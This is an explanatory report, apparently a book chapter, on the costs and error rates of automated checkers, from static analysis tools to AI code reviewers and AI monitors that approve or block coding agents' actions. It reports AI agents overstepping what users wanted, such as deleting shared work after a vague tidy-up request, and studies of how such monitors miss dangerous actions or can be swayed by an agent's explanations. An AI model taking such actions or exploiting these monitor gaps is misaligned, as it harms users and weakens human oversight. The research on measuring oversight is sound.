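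Errors by automated systems can be expensive when nobody checks for them. Automatic pricing programs once offered a textbook for $23 million, and another failure priced thousands of products at a penny, costing many small sellers up to £100,000. A manager with the power to override the prices could have stopped either mistake. An experiment in which no such failure occurs will underestimate the value of that power, even if most of the overrides it records lose money.

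The participants in the 2015 experiments who chose the model without seeing its results also trusted it too much. They expected its forecasts to fall within five percentiles of the correct answer more than twice as often as they did. These participants earned more than people who bet on their own forecasts, but only because the model happened to be better. They could not have noticed if the researchers had given them a worse one.

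## Software teams: automatic checkers that programmers keep or switch off

Programmers, like Zara's country managers, can usually ignore the automatic advice they get. But they get far more of it than the managers do, and their systems record whether anyone changed the code after a warning. Google and Facebook have described years of experience with automatic checkers, including a case in which programmers ignored a tool that was usually right.

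A static analysis tool examines a program's source code without running it and flags passages that probably contain a mistake. Software engineers usually use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of the tool's warnings that are wrong. This share equals one minus the hit rate and is different from the false-alarm rate.

### Google's ceiling on useless warnings

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes checks that most of Google's software engineers used every day. Some enforce a consistent style, and others look for patterns that almost always indicate a bug, such as a safety test that can never fail because the programmer gave it two inputs in the wrong order. When Google introduced a check for an easily overlooked arithmetic mistake, the check found 31 instances in code that had already passed human review.

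Google counts a warning against a tool, as an "effective false positive", if a programmer sees it and takes no useful action. This includes correct warnings that nobody understands, but not mistaken ones that prompt someone to tidy up the code. One check was always right, but about once a week a programmer who misunderstood how a certain function worked reported its warning as wrong. The team added an explanation to the warning, and the reports stopped.

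The acceptable rate of such warnings depends on how much they disrupt work. Some checks run in the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and a warning there stops all progress until the programmer fixes the code. Google allows no effective false positives at that stage, but allows up to 10% during code review, when a colleague reads a proposed change before it joins the shared code. People expect imperfect comments then and weigh them before acting.

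Each warning in Google's code review comes with a "Please fix" button for the reviewer and a "Not useful" button that the reviewer or the code's author can click. A "Not useful" click sends a report to the team that owns the check. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for a check goes above 10%, Google disables the check until its authors improve it. Each day in January 2018, there were about 250 "Not useful" clicks and more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks, a ratio of about 5%.

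These clicks are a rough measure of effective false positives. Someone who ignores a warning clicks neither button, so a check that most people ignore could still have a good ratio. The paper's first author chose the 10% ceiling "somewhat arbitrarily", though it has since seemed to suit programmers and matches the limit at other companies.

Google had tried a less demanding approach first. In 2006 it began running a tool called FindBugs every night and listing the results on a web page, which few engineers visited. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 of the warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of these and fixed 16%. Many of the warnings identified real bugs that were not important enough to fix. A later version posted the warnings in code review, but programmers lost confidence in it because of the effective false positives, and Google dropped it in 2011.

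### The same warnings at a different time

Facebook's tool Infer checks code for problems, including errors that can crash an app. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) reports that Infer at first ran once a night on all the code for the company's Android app. The Infer team picked 20 to 30 issues and assigned each to the programmer who seemed best able to deal with it. Programmers fixed almost none of these issues, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were wrong.

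The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review. Programmers fixed over 70% of the issues, although the analysis and the share of wrong warnings had not changed.

Facebook's programmers gave two reasons why warnings are more useful during code review. First, they already have the code in mind, whereas someone who gets a warning while working on something else has to stop and remember how the flagged code fits together. Second, a code review comment goes to the person who has just made the change, while a warning from a nightly list may go to someone who has never worked on that part of the app, perhaps because the person who wrote it has left the company. The team tries to keep Infer's average running time to 15 or 20 minutes, because an hour later the programmer may have moved on to other work.

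The comparison may exaggerate the effect of timing, because the two sets of warnings concerned different bugs. The nightly list covered all the code, while the comments in code review covered only problems the new change had introduced. Bugs in old code have already survived testing and everyday use, so they tend to matter less. In a Google survey, programmers considered 74% of the issues the compiler flagged to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in use. Facebook's first attempt also involved very few warnings. Even so, a tool with a hit rate of about 80% had achieved almost nothing, so accuracy alone can't have made it useful later.

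Late warnings also compete with other work for engineers' attention. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) explains that engineers usually receive warnings about finished changes in a task list, where one engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting. An important warning can get lost among them, and someone may spend hours on a problem that turns out not to exist.

Lists of warnings do work for people whose job is to read them. Distefano and colleagues describe Zoncolan, a second Facebook tool, which looks for security and privacy flaws. Its most reliable kinds of warning go straight to the programmer during code review. Less certain ones go to a security engineer on duty, and the rest go on a list that security engineers search when they examine a project. Facebook accepts more false alarms from this tool because a missed security flaw can do a lot of harm.

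People acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's reports, and the tool found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected. Over six months, it caught 211 severe bugs during code review and 122 through the list, even though only about a third of its categories were active in code review. Facebook knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but missed. The true number could be much higher, because the company can count a miss only after someone finds the bug another way.

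### When reading warnings stops paying

Suppose it takes a programmer 10 minutes to check a warning, and catching a real bug early saves 5 hours after allowing for the time to fix it. Under the cost-loss rule, checking warnings breaks even when 3.3% of them (10 minutes divided by 300) point to real bugs. At that rate, a programmer checks 30 warnings to find one bug, which takes the same 5 hours that the bug's early discovery saves. At any higher rate, checking every warning saves time on average.

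Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied a checker at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where programmers took 10 to 20 minutes to check a typical warning. Of 433 warnings in the company's advertising software, 105 (24%) were real bugs. Programmers therefore spent between 41 and 82 minutes checking warnings for every real bug. If each bug would otherwise have taken up 5 hours, the checker was well worth using.

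At Google, by contrast, a check that was wrong three times out of four would not have lasted long. Tencent's programmers had to review every warning, and a second person then checked the ones they had rejected. Google's management usually doesn't require engineers to use these tools, so a check lasts only if they are willing to keep using it.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a fuller version of the calculation, which they use for OpenAI's AI code reviewer. The value of showing someone a warning is

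P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If checking a warning takes time c, a correct warning saves S, and a false alarm does further harm F, the break-even hit rate is (c + F)/(S + F). F covers harm beyond the time spent checking, such as a new bug introduced by an unnecessary change.

| Time to check a warning | Time saved per real bug | Further cost of a false alarm | Break-even hit rate |
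|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 hours | None | 3.3% |
| 20 minutes | 5 hours | None | 6.7% |
| 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 minutes | 12% |
| 1 hour | 5 hours | None | 20% |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | None | 33% |
| 20 minutes | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 43% |

None of these figures is close to the 90% that Google demands. When checking a warning takes 10 minutes and each bug found saves 5 hours, the break-even point would reach 90% only if each false alarm wasted 43 hours beyond the check itself.

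### Why programmers drop tools that would save time

Part of the explanation may be that catching a typical real bug saves less than 5 hours. Google's engineers fixed only 16% of the warnings they reviewed in 2009. If only one real bug in ten would have taken up 5 hours of someone's time, and the rest would have done no harm, catching a real bug saves 30 minutes on average and the break-even point rises to 33%.

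Checking can also take much longer than 10 minutes. In a 2025 talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that she had several times thought a comment from the AI reviewer was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. A programmer who gave up after 10 minutes would have counted those comments as false alarms.

The person who reads a warning may not be the one who benefits. A programmer who spends 10 minutes on a warning today might save a colleague 5 hours next year, and that colleague would never learn about the bug. The programmer notices every false alarm but never sees the crashes that the warnings prevent. A company that cares about total hours should therefore want its programmers to read many more warnings than they would choose to for their own benefit.

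The calculation also treats each warning separately, but a false alarm can affect how people treat the next one. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski and colleagues say programmers have a strong bias towards ignoring static analysis, and any false positive gives them an excuse. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026), a review of research on security checkers, found that over two-thirds of the papers mentioned false positives as a recurring problem. It says the wasted time can make programmers trust a tool less. This loss of trust resembles algorithm aversion, but a programmer who has seen nine out of ten warnings turn out to be false may simply have learned how often the tool is right.

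Suppose a company can run a checker at two settings. The sensitive setting produces 200 warnings a month, 30 of them real bugs, and the strict one produces 40, 20 of them real. Each warning takes 10 minutes to read, and each bug found saves 5 hours. If programmers read every warning, the sensitive setting saves about 117 hours a month after subtracting reading time, and the strict one saves about 93. The company should therefore choose the sensitive setting, even though 85% of its warnings are false.

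But if the false alarms lead programmers to skip half the warnings at random, the sensitive setting saves only about 58 hours. It also catches 15 bugs, fewer than the 20 that the strict setting catches if people read all its warnings. The sensitive setting is better only if people read at least 80% of its warnings. False alarms can therefore cause programmers to miss real bugs when they are free to ignore the tool. The loss would be smaller if programmers could tell at a glance which warnings to skip.

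Teams can also filter the warnings before a person sees them. Du and colleagues tested several ways of using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to identify false alarms at Tencent. The best combined a language model with static analysis and removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real bugs. The average cost of the methods tested ranged from a tenth of a cent to 12 cents per warning.

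The filter saves time only if it rarely discards real bugs. Removing 94% of Tencent's 328 false alarms would save about 51 hours of reading at 10 minutes each. If each real bug is worth 5 hours, the filter could wrongly discard about 10 of the 105 real bugs before the losses cancelled out the saving. Discarding a single security flaw might cancel it out.

### OpenAI's choice to miss some bugs

AI code reviewers also comment on proposed changes, but they can look for a wider range of problems than static analysis can. OpenAI trained one as part of its coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the reviewer checks whether a change does what its author said it should, reads related code elsewhere in the project, and runs tests.

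Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower detection rate from their automatic reviewer in return for fewer false alarms. They argue that defences often fail because people stop using those they find too slow or noisy. Even correct comments can be a nuisance, such as one about a spelling mistake in a researcher's private notes. Users can adjust the balance through written instructions to the reviewer, since an experiment that one person will run once needs less scrutiny than a payment system.

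The company makes the opposite choice when it uses automatic checks to train a coding model. No person has to read those warnings, so false alarms waste little time, and catching as many errors as possible matters more.

To measure the hit rate, OpenAI had experienced software engineers rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Comments from GPT-5-Codex were less likely to be wrong or unimportant than those from the general-purpose model GPT-5. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Trębacz warned in her talk that even experts find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain, so these ratings are an uncertain measure of the hit rate.

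Within OpenAI, where the tool reviewed every proposed change, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. That figure doesn't measure how many comments were correct either, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment or make a needless change to satisfy a wrong one. If half the comments saved 5 hours each, the tool would be far above the break-even points in the table. OpenAI also says that over 80% of reactions to the comments were positive and that fewer changes later needed bug fixes. It gives no figures for the fall in bug fixes, and it was evaluating its own product.

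The reviewer seems slightly less useful for code written by AI. It commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had written without human help, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on AI-written code. The difference could mean that more of its comments on such code are wrong, but people may also care less about fixing a draft that took them no effort.

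The bugs the reviewer misses are a bigger worry. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may overlook its own mistakes, and those misses would not lower the share of comments that lead to changes. OpenAI therefore tested the reviewer on bugs that people had confirmed in its own code. At every level of computing power tested, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in AI-written code, and its detection rate fell faster on AI-written code as computing power was reduced. The test can't measure how often the reviewer and people both miss a bug, because it included only bugs that people had identified.

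A reviewer that flags a change only when it is confident of a bug also misses more bugs, so its approval is weaker evidence that code is safe. Suppose one change in ten has a serious bug and the reviewer flags half of those changes, with very few false alarms. About 5% of the changes it approves still have a serious bug. Trębacz said that some people at OpenAI had already begun to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe. If they read the code less carefully, the company could miss some of the bugs that human reviewers used to catch.

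### How programmers treat AI comments on public projects

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 programmers and found that 93% had seen an AI tool comment on a change they were reviewing. It also found that 89% check whether such comments are valid, so for nearly everyone, time spent checking offsets some of the tools' benefit.

Studies of what happens after an automatic checker comments on code give very different results, largely because they count different things. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments on 341 open-source projects written mainly in Python. People had marked 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex. Marking a comment as resolved closes the discussion but doesn't prove that anyone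 changed the code.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to 300 open-source projects by checking whether specific code proposed in review comments became part of the project. Programmers adopted 16.6% of the suggestions from AI tools and 56.5% of those from human reviewers.

| Study | What counted as acting on AI feedback | Share |
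|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code after a comment | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the comment as resolved | 55% to 73%, depending on the tool |
| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code became part of the project | 16.6% |

Quality alone does not explain the gap between AI and human suggestions, because a human reviewer can also refuse to approve a change until the author responds, and can explain or revise a suggestion. Of the reviews that an AI tool started, 85% to 87% ended after its first comment, with no reply from anyone. Code grew longer and more complex after programmers adopted AI suggestions than after they adopted human ones. Extra complexity may be justified, for example if the new code handles a rare error, but it can also make later work harder. A high adoption rate would therefore not guarantee that the advice was good.

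Cynthia and colleagues also looked at why people leave comments unresolved. About 93% of these comments got no reply. Among 470 that did, programmers had accepted the advice in 114 cases without marking the comment as resolved. In 112 cases they had written the code that way on purpose, often for reasons the AI tool could not detect, and in 67 the suggestion was wrong. People who reply may not be typical, so these numbers don't show why the others stayed silent.

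Comments that included a ready-made code change were the most likely to be resolved, and long or complicated comments were less likely to be resolved. Google had also found that its checks worked better when they offered a fix. A ready-made change makes a warning easier to act on, and a short comment is easier to read, so both can make a tool more useful without improving its hit rate.

*CodeReviewBench* (2026) compares 15 AI reviewers and finds the same conflict between misses and false alarms that OpenAI describes. Tools that comment more find more problems, but they also make suggestions that are less certain and that programmers ignore. Which tools rank highest depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. Programmers responded after about 32% to 61% of reviews, depending on the tool. The study attributes this range mainly to how teams use the tools, because tools with low response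 rates typically run inside automated systems where nobody is expected to reply.

Tools also differ in what they comment on, so the tool whose comments people resolve most often can be the one that leads to the fewest bug fixes. Only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments concerned what Cynthia and colleagues call functional defects, where something is missing or works incorrectly. Many of the others were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code. For Cursor and Codex, the share was about 88%. For every 100 comments each tool made, people therefore resolved about 13 functional-defect comments from Copilot, 59 from Cursor and 49 from Codex. A team choosing by the share of comments resolved would pick Copilot, but one that mainly wanted to catch bugs might prefer either of the others.

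## AI systems that check AI work: measured errors and review costs

Programmers can dismiss an AI code reviewer's comments, but some companies now let an AI checker reject another AI system's work, or block its actions, before any person has looked. AI systems produce work much faster than people can read it, so the checker may be the only reviewer for most of that work. Its false alarms send good work back to the people whose reviewing it was supposed to reduce, and people may not notice the errors it misses until those errors cause harm.

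### Checkers that reject correct work

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five language models, and no people, as overseers of an AI assistant's recommendations. In a typical task, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville that is cheap and has good food and service. The assistant recommends a restaurant, and the overseer reads customer reviews and accepts or rejects the recommendation. The researchers built 19 such tasks from real Yelp reviews. Half of the recommendations met every criterion. The other half failed exactly one, and the overseer's reviews always included one that revealed the failure.

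The researchers kept the recommendations and reviews the same and changed how they presented them. Some recommendations came alone, and others came with a trace, an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken, such as checking each criterion in turn. The researchers wrote the traces from templates, so the traces didn't describe real work. The most elaborate kind included a claim that the assistant had double-checked the criterion that the restaurant failed.

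A confident trace made the overseers reject more good work, rather than accept more bad work as might be expected. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, a detailed trace cut the average miss rate from 1.4% to 0% but raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%.

Suppose the overseers check 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. Without a trace, they miss 7 flawed ones (1.4% of 500) and reject 195 good ones (39% of 500). With a detailed trace, they miss none and reject 300 good ones. The trace prevents 7 misses but adds 105 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss does more than 15 times (105/7) as much harm as a false alarm.

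That figure applies only when half the work is flawed. If the share of flawed work is s, the break-even ratio is

15 × (1 − s)/s.

At a base rate of 20%, a miss would have to be 60 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 5% it would have to be 285 times as bad. At 5%, only about 12% of rejections would be correct even among overseers who saw no trace.

The ratio of 15 is also imprecise, because the 1.4% miss rate comes from only about four misses in 285 judgements. With two misses instead of four, the ratio would have been 30. The evidence for the rise in false alarms is much stronger. Each step up in trace detail raised the odds of rejecting good work by 44% (95% confidence interval 28% to 63%).

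| Overseer | False alarms, no trace | False alarms, most elaborate trace | Same trace, reviews name the restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% | – |

The increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance. For the other three, naming the restaurant in each review removed much of the problem. Without names, the overseer's output in about 60% of false alarms stated that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Adding the names eliminated these statements, but false alarms still rose with the detail of the trace. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer treated a criterion as failed because no review confirmed it.

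With Gemma, a company could send a person only the rejections in which the model has low confidence. Gemma's stated confidence was about 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected a recommendation than when it correctly accepted one. Qwen's confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it was wrong and 94.9 when it was right, so it was almost no use for identifying errors.

Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the trace before the checker sees it, and regularly measuring false alarms on work known to be good. Their near-perfect detection rates are weak evidence of how well checkers catch errors that are hard to see, because the evidence against every bad recommendation was on the page. A trace might help a checker find a hidden error, or it might help conceal the error.

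### The cost of checking too little

A checker can also miss errors because it doesn't look for them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested this with one reviewer, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked AI-written briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts, such as a number from the wrong quarter.

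The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worth doing if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

In the main comparison, the reviewer saw the same 40 drafts under different conditions, and 12 of them (30%) contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it let no errors through. When he told it that only 3% of drafts had errors, it made no lookups for 29 of the 40 drafts, and 9 of the 12 errors reached the client.

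The misinformed reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft, which saved 21 minutes, but it let an error through in 22.5% of drafts. At 600 minutes lost per escaped error, that averages 135 minutes per draft, for a net loss of 114 minutes. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if an escaped error wasted less than about 95 minutes.

Those minutes are calculated from the time penalties in the instructions, and nobody actually spent them. If the penalty for an error had been one hour instead of ten, a full check would not have been worthwhile even at the true error rate of 30%. The 22.5% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 35%. At 10 hours per error, that is 60 to 210 minutes per draft, so the reviewer lost time even at the low end.

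The reviewer acted sensibly given the 3% error rate it was told to expect. At that rate, a user would lose 18 minutes on average by skipping the check and 27 by doing it, so an ideal user with the same false belief would have skipped it every time. The reviewer also corrected every error exposed by a line it looked up, so the experiment measures the harm from starting with the wrong base rate rather than from careless reading.

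Warning the reviewer helped little. In another condition, Lijo again gave the 3% figure but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified but checked nothing. Errors still got through in 17.5% of drafts.

The reviewer also tended to check everything or nothing, although partial checks were useful. In a separate test that limited the number of lookups, one lookup caught 32% of the errors, three caught 48% and nine caught them all.

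Too much checking also wastes money and time. Lijo had a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, write 20 briefs, planted no errors in them, and didn't tell Sonnet how reliable they were. Sonnet checked every line and found nothing to correct. Writing with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long. Haiku made no errors in 140 briefs in the study, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At these prices, a company could have stopped reviewing after about 67 briefs without errors.

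Lijo also recalculates the results of an earlier experiment, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a problem chosen to be too hard for the AI model GPT-4. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Using GPT-4 therefore saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but raised the share of wrong answers by 24.5 percentage points, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have had too little at stake to check its answers carefully.

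### Assumed error rates for food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, but a 2025 law requires states to pay at least 5% of the cost from October 2027 if their payment errors (overpayments and underpayments) reach 6% of benefits. States can avoid some errors by having an experienced worker double-check a case before the first payment, but they don't have enough staff to check every detail of every case.

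Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways to direct these checks. In the first, a risk score ranks the cases, and reviewers search the riskiest ones for errors. In the second, a language model reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies for reviewers to check. In the third, which combines the two, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

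Chohlas-Wood's simulation uses real payment errors that government auditors found in 2024, but no language model read the case files and no reviewers checked flags. Instead, he assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. He also assumes that the AI can't detect errors that depend on information missing from the file, such as wages from a job the household didn't report.

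Suppose a set of case files contains 100 visible errors. The AI flags 80 of them and adds 20 false flags. At 5 minutes per flag, reviewers spend 500 minutes checking all 100 flags and correct 64 of the 80 flagged errors, or one every 7.8 minutes. The same calculation gives the effect of lowering each rate from 80% to 60%.

| Rate reduced from 80% to 60% | Errors corrected per 100 visible errors | Minutes of review per corrected error |
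|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 7.8 |
| Errors that the AI flags | 48 | 7.8 |
| Flags that are real errors | 64 | 10.4 |
| Real errors that reviewers correct | 48 | 10.4 |

A lower detection rate leaves more errors in place but doesn't make the remaining review work less efficient. More false flags waste reviewers' time without letting more errors through. A lower correction rate leaves more errors in place and also wastes reviewers' time.

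In the full simulation, 27 states (counting Washington, DC) started with an error rate of at least 6%. Risk scores alone brought 25 of them below that level, AI flags alone brought 19, and the two combined brought 26. In states where both risk scores alone and the combination got the rate below 6%, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time as the combination.

| Assumption changed | States below 6% with AI flags alone | States below 6% with both | Cost of risk scores alone, relative to both |
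|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 26 | 7 times |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 | – |
| Reviewers correct 60% of real flagged errors | 17 | 24 | – |
| Each flag takes 10 minutes instead of 5 | 19 | 26 | 4.2 times |
| AI detects fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 | – |
| Ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% | 19 | 27 | 2.8 times |
| Ordinary searches take 5 minutes instead of 10 | 19 | 26 | 3.5 times |

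The combined performance of the AI and the reviewers depends more on the correction rate than on the detection rate because reviewers don't search a flagged case any further. If the AI misses the only error in a case, someone may still find it later in an ordinary search, but a flagged error that the reviewer fails to correct will remain.

Chohlas-Wood never varies the share of flags that are real on its own. The closest test doubles the time per flag, which does as much harm in AI-only review as lowering that share from 80% to 40%. But the test probably understates the harm from false flags in the combined approach, because a case whose only flag is false would also be left out of the ordinary search.

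The sevenfold difference depends heavily on what the simulation assumes about people working without AI. It assumes that an ordinary search takes 10 minutes for each part of a case, such as earned income, and succeeds half the time. In a case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced workers checked both earned and unearned income in under 5 minutes, which would take 20 minutes in the simulation. Making the searches either faster or more successful reduces the difference to about threefold, but he doesn't test both changes together.

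For many states, reaching the 6% threshold matters more than the cost of the reviews, which is usually far below the smallest penalty. California could reach it with AI flags alone, using about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores alone would need. Massachusetts could not reach it with AI flags alone because too many of its errors can't be detected from the file. The cost estimates leave out the price of building the AI tool and the delay to households whose applications get false flags.

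### Automatic permission for AI agents

Companies have published some error rates for AI checkers in everyday use. Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. In "auto mode", a second AI model decides instead. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

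Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, run unchecked. For everything else, a fast first stage either allows or blocks the action, and tends to block. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one blocked.

The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Chen and colleagues found that explanations can also make a checker more likely to reject, which hiding them should prevent. Anthropic also tried hiding the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

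The full system had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, for example by deleting shared work after a vague request to tidy up. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

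The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 100,000 actions, adding the second stage lets through about 10 more dangerous ones and prevents about 8,100 false alarms, or about 780 for each extra miss. After a false alarm, the agent usually retries once, looking for another way to do the task. If a retry wastes a minute, the second stage is worth having unless a miss wastes more than 13 hours. Recovering from the deletion of a company's live database could easily take longer than that, but users might switch off a checker that blocked one action in twelve.

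Frequent blocks don't show that a checker is catching real problems, because the blocks could be false alarms. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's agents had an action blocked in roughly 10% of sessions, and calls this evidence that the checker is doing real work. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

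OpenAI uses a similar checker for its coding agent, Codex. The agent can work freely inside a restricted area of the computer called a sandbox but needs permission to do anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on use within OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission. The checker approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. People therefore had to step in about 200 times less often than if they had approved every request themselves.

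The OpenAI checker refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had also approved. The other 0.9% were false alarms if the users were right, but if some users had approved without reading, the checker may have caught dangerous actions that they missed.

### People who approve by habit

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests by Anthropic's first count and 97% by a later one. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay attention when a decision seems to matter.

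Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human testers on the same dangerous commands. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode let through. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

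The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a mistake. They might have caught more in a project they cared about. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for either side of this comparison, which matters because a checker can catch more danger by blocking more.

Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model judged how serious the harm was.

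Auto mode did much worse in an independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests where the goal was clear but the user hadn't said exactly what the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because it doesn't check edits to project files, which can also do damage.

| Who or what decided | Dangerous actions tested | Share caught | False-alarm rate |
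|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage only | 52 real cases at Anthropic | 93% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 52 real cases at Anthropic | 83% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 89% | Not reported |
| Paid testers | The same commands | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, independent test | Actions after deliberately vague requests | 19% | – |
| OpenAI's checker | Artificial cases | 90% | Up to about 1% of requests |

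Only the two rows about clearly dangerous commands compare a machine and people on the same cases. The 19% doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose vague requests, which are much harder to judge. That figure is barely above what the testers achieved on easy cases, but nobody has measured how many of the vague cases people would catch. Anthropic has also changed the checker since that test.

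Many users don't review their agents' actions at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and almost half of active users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. For these people, a checker that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a clear improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that the checker may be worse for someone who reads every request carefully.

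Careful reading takes time, though. In OpenAI's example, a person who spent one minute on each of the 720 requests would need 12 hours for every 10,000 actions. Suppose 10 of those requests are dangerous, the automatic checker misses one, and the careful person catches them all. The person's review is then worthwhile only if that one miss would do more harm than losing 12 hours of work. If only one request in 10,000 actions were dangerous and the checker still missed one in ten, a miss would have to do more harm than losing 120 hours. Some mistakes on a company's live systems are that harmful, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves. Someone who approves by habit and catches only 14% of dangerous requests would do worse than the automatic checker, however harmful a miss is.

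## The least benefit an AI oversight tool must deliver to be adopted

An AI oversight tool, such as one of these checkers, is worth adopting only if the loss it prevents per output, on average, exceeds the cost to the company of running it and reviewing its flags. This condition accounts for misses, false alarms and reviewers' time.

### The condition for one output

As in the earlier formula, s is the base rate, H the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Write k for the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct, and L for the loss from an error that gets through. Each review costs r, and running the tool costs m per output. The tool pays when

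s × H × k × L > r × [sH + (1 − s)F] + m.

The left side is the loss avoided per output. The square brackets contain the share of outputs that the tool flags, including false alarms.

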